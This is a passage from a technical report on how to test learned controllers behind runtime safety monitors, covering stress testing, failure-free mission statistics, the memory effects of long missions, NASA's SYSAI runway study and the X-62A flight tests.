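Every run starts from the beginning, so long missions take a long time to test. If a simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, a ten-hour mission takes six minutes, and 10,000 missions take about 42 days on one processor. Starting from memory states saved late in earlier missions would save time, but the search would cover only those starting states.

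Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft. The method found likely scenarios that led to near mid-air collisions, and they passed the results to the development team. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found likelier failures more efficiently.

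These results show that the method can find failures in systems with hidden memory, but not that it finds all the important ones. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that it can miss particularly rare failures and tends to return to failures similar to those it has already found. They propose searching mostly in a fast, simplified simulator and less often in a detailed one. In preliminary tests in a grid world, this reduced the number of detailed simulations needed.

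### What failure-free testing can support

To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs missions drawn at random from the conditions of actual use. A search that finds no failure doesn't provide this estimate, because its disturbances are selected by the search method rather than drawn at random from those conditions.

Suppose $n$ independent missions all finish without a failure. If the true failure rate per mission were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the tester needs

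$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Claimed failure rate | Missions without a failure |
|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by the claimed rate gives a quick approximation. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

If a failure occurs, the tester can't repair the system and keep counting the earlier missions, because those tested a different system. A test plan that allows one failure without a repair needs about 4,740 missions to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000, and the tester has to choose that plan before testing starts.

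Steps should not be counted as independent trials, even though a short test contains thousands of them, because an error early in a mission can cause a failure much later. Suppose ten missions of 36,000 steps each finish without a failure. Treating the 360,000 steps as independent would give a failure rate below about 1 in 120,000 steps. But suppose the controller forms a wrong estimate just after the reset in 5% of missions, and this estimate always leads to a failure later in the mission. The chance that all ten missions avoid it is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, so ten missions without a failure are quite likely even when 1 mission in 20 fails.

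For quantities such as the share of steps with an alarm, statisticians can estimate how much information dependent steps provide. If any two of a mission's $m$ steps have correlation $\rho$, the steps are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 6,000 steps and a correlation of only 0.01, this comes to 98. However long the mission, the number can't exceed $1/\rho$, or 100 in this case. Real correlations usually weaken with distance, but a fact stored until the next reset can connect the first step with the last.

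### From one-minute tests to ten-hour missions

Even without memory, success over one minute can be weak evidence about ten hours. Suppose 2,995 one-minute tests support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 per minute. If each minute is independent and equally risky, the resulting limit for a ten-hour mission is

$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 0.45$$

So the tests are compatible with almost half of the long missions failing.

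With persistent memory, the later minutes may also be riskier than the first. A memory store may fill up, sensor errors may accumulate, or the vehicle may brake on ice and carry the wrong estimate into the next stop. One-minute tests that each start from a reset cannot find a failure that takes at least an hour to develop, however many are run.

The straightforward solution is to run full-length missions. On one simulator running in real time, 2,995 ten-hour missions would take 29,950 hours, or 3.4 years. A hundred simulators at ten times real-time speed would take 30 hours, so this is possible for some machines. It's much harder with physical tests.

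Shorter tests can start from controller memory states saved at random times during long missions. If the tester also restores the matching physical state and the monitor's memory, these tests include some of the effects of long operation. The tester still has to run enough independent long missions to collect the states, because states from the same mission, however many there are, share whatever was unusual about it.

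If the controller is proved to forget everything within ten seconds, a one-minute test covers nearly all the effects of its memory. Battery charge, brake temperature and the monitor's own memory can still change over hours, so tests need to set their starting values separately. A measured forgetting time is a much weaker reason to rely on short tests, because it is only a lower bound on the true time.

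### The SYSAI study

NASA's SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) is a tool for finding the conditions under which a learned system works. Using the X-Plane flight simulator, He and Schumann applied it to a camera-based network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The tests ran in real time, and each trip down the runway took about three minutes.

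Because so few runs are available per day, SYSAI chooses new ones using a statistical model that predicts a run's result from conditions such as the aircraft's starting position. It picks a run where the model is uncertain or where success seems to turn into failure, then updates the model with the result. This produces a map of safe and unsafe conditions, which the engineers turn into rules for the monitor.

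The light strongly affected performance. The network had learned only from images taken at 09:00. Its success rate at staying within 40 ft of the centreline was satisfactory in the morning and higher around noon, but it fell after 14:00. By mid-afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the system effectively stopped working. The resulting rule allows operation between 09:00 and 14:30. This seems to include half an hour of declining performance, and clock time is a crude substitute for the shadow's position, which varies with the date and runway.

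He and Schumann also simulated dirt on the camera lens and compared two networks. One performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. The other performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when it detects dirt in a critical area, and a rule limits how often it can switch. Switching between two learned networks can improve performance, but neither is a verified backup, so the design also includes a conventional backup.

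The monitor allows brief violations of its rules to avoid raising too many false alarms. For example, one rule lets the aircraft point to the right for up to ten seconds when it is already on the right side of the runway. At a taxi speed of 5 m/s, the aircraft moves 1.7 m closer to the edge in that time if it points 2° to the right, and 8.7 m closer if it points 10° to the right. The position limit has to leave enough room for the 8.7 m movement.

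SYSAI's runs shouldn't go into the formula for failure-free missions, because the tool selected many of them near the boundary of safe operation. At three minutes each, 2,995 randomly chosen runs would take just over six days on one simulator, so a separate estimate of the failure rate looks feasible. He and Schumann report no rates of missed hazards or false alarms for the finished monitor. They mention a network that uses several consecutive images only as a possible alternative, so the study offers little evidence about memory that persists between runs.

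### Flight tests of the X-62A

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers under supervision used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental control software. Its safety system can disengage that software and return control to a pilot on board. In April 2024 DARPA announced that learned agents had flown the aircraft in close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. According to DARPA, the safety pilots could switch the agents off but never had to during the dogfights.

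This shows that learned controllers can fly a real fighter in demanding manoeuvres with a safety system in place. But the announcement did not report the rates of missed hazards or false alarms, the number of automatic disengagements, or whether the agents had memory and, if so, how that memory behaved after a handover. The human pilots also served as a second monitor, which makes the automatic one harder to judge.

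DARPA reported 21 test flights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during them, so the flights aren't a sample of one fixed system. Even if all 21 had used identical software and none had failed, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 13% per flight, with 95% confidence.

### Renewing the evidence after a change

Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply to one monitor with one model in one set of operating conditions. A result for an earlier controller may not hold for its replacement, even if the monitor is the same. What has to be renewed depends on the change:

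| Change | What can remain valid | What to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or architecture for the controller | proof of a command check that doesn't depend on the controller | forgetting time, reachable memory states, alarm thresholds, handover tests, mission failure and false-alarm rates |
| New monitor | measurements of the machine, and of the controller running alone | proof of the code, response times, fault and handover tests, mission failure and false-alarm rates |
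| New operating conditions | proof that the code follows its rule | assumptions about the machine, sensors and backup, alarm thresholds, mission failure and false-alarm rates |

Past missions show only what happened with the old controller, and a new one may drive the machine into conditions where an unnoticed error in the monitor matters.

To find new weaknesses, Lee and colleagues use a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which runs two simulators in parallel and rewards sequences in which only the new system fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, which ACAS X was due to replace. The same method could compare two versions of a learned controller behind the same monitor. It misses failures that both versions share, so the tester should also replay the sequences that caused earlier failures and repeat the ordinary search.

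A change in operating conditions can be important even when the software stays the same. If an operator starts resetting a robot once a week instead of once a day, its memory can reach states that it never reached in earlier missions. The evidence from one-day missions covers only the first day after each reset.
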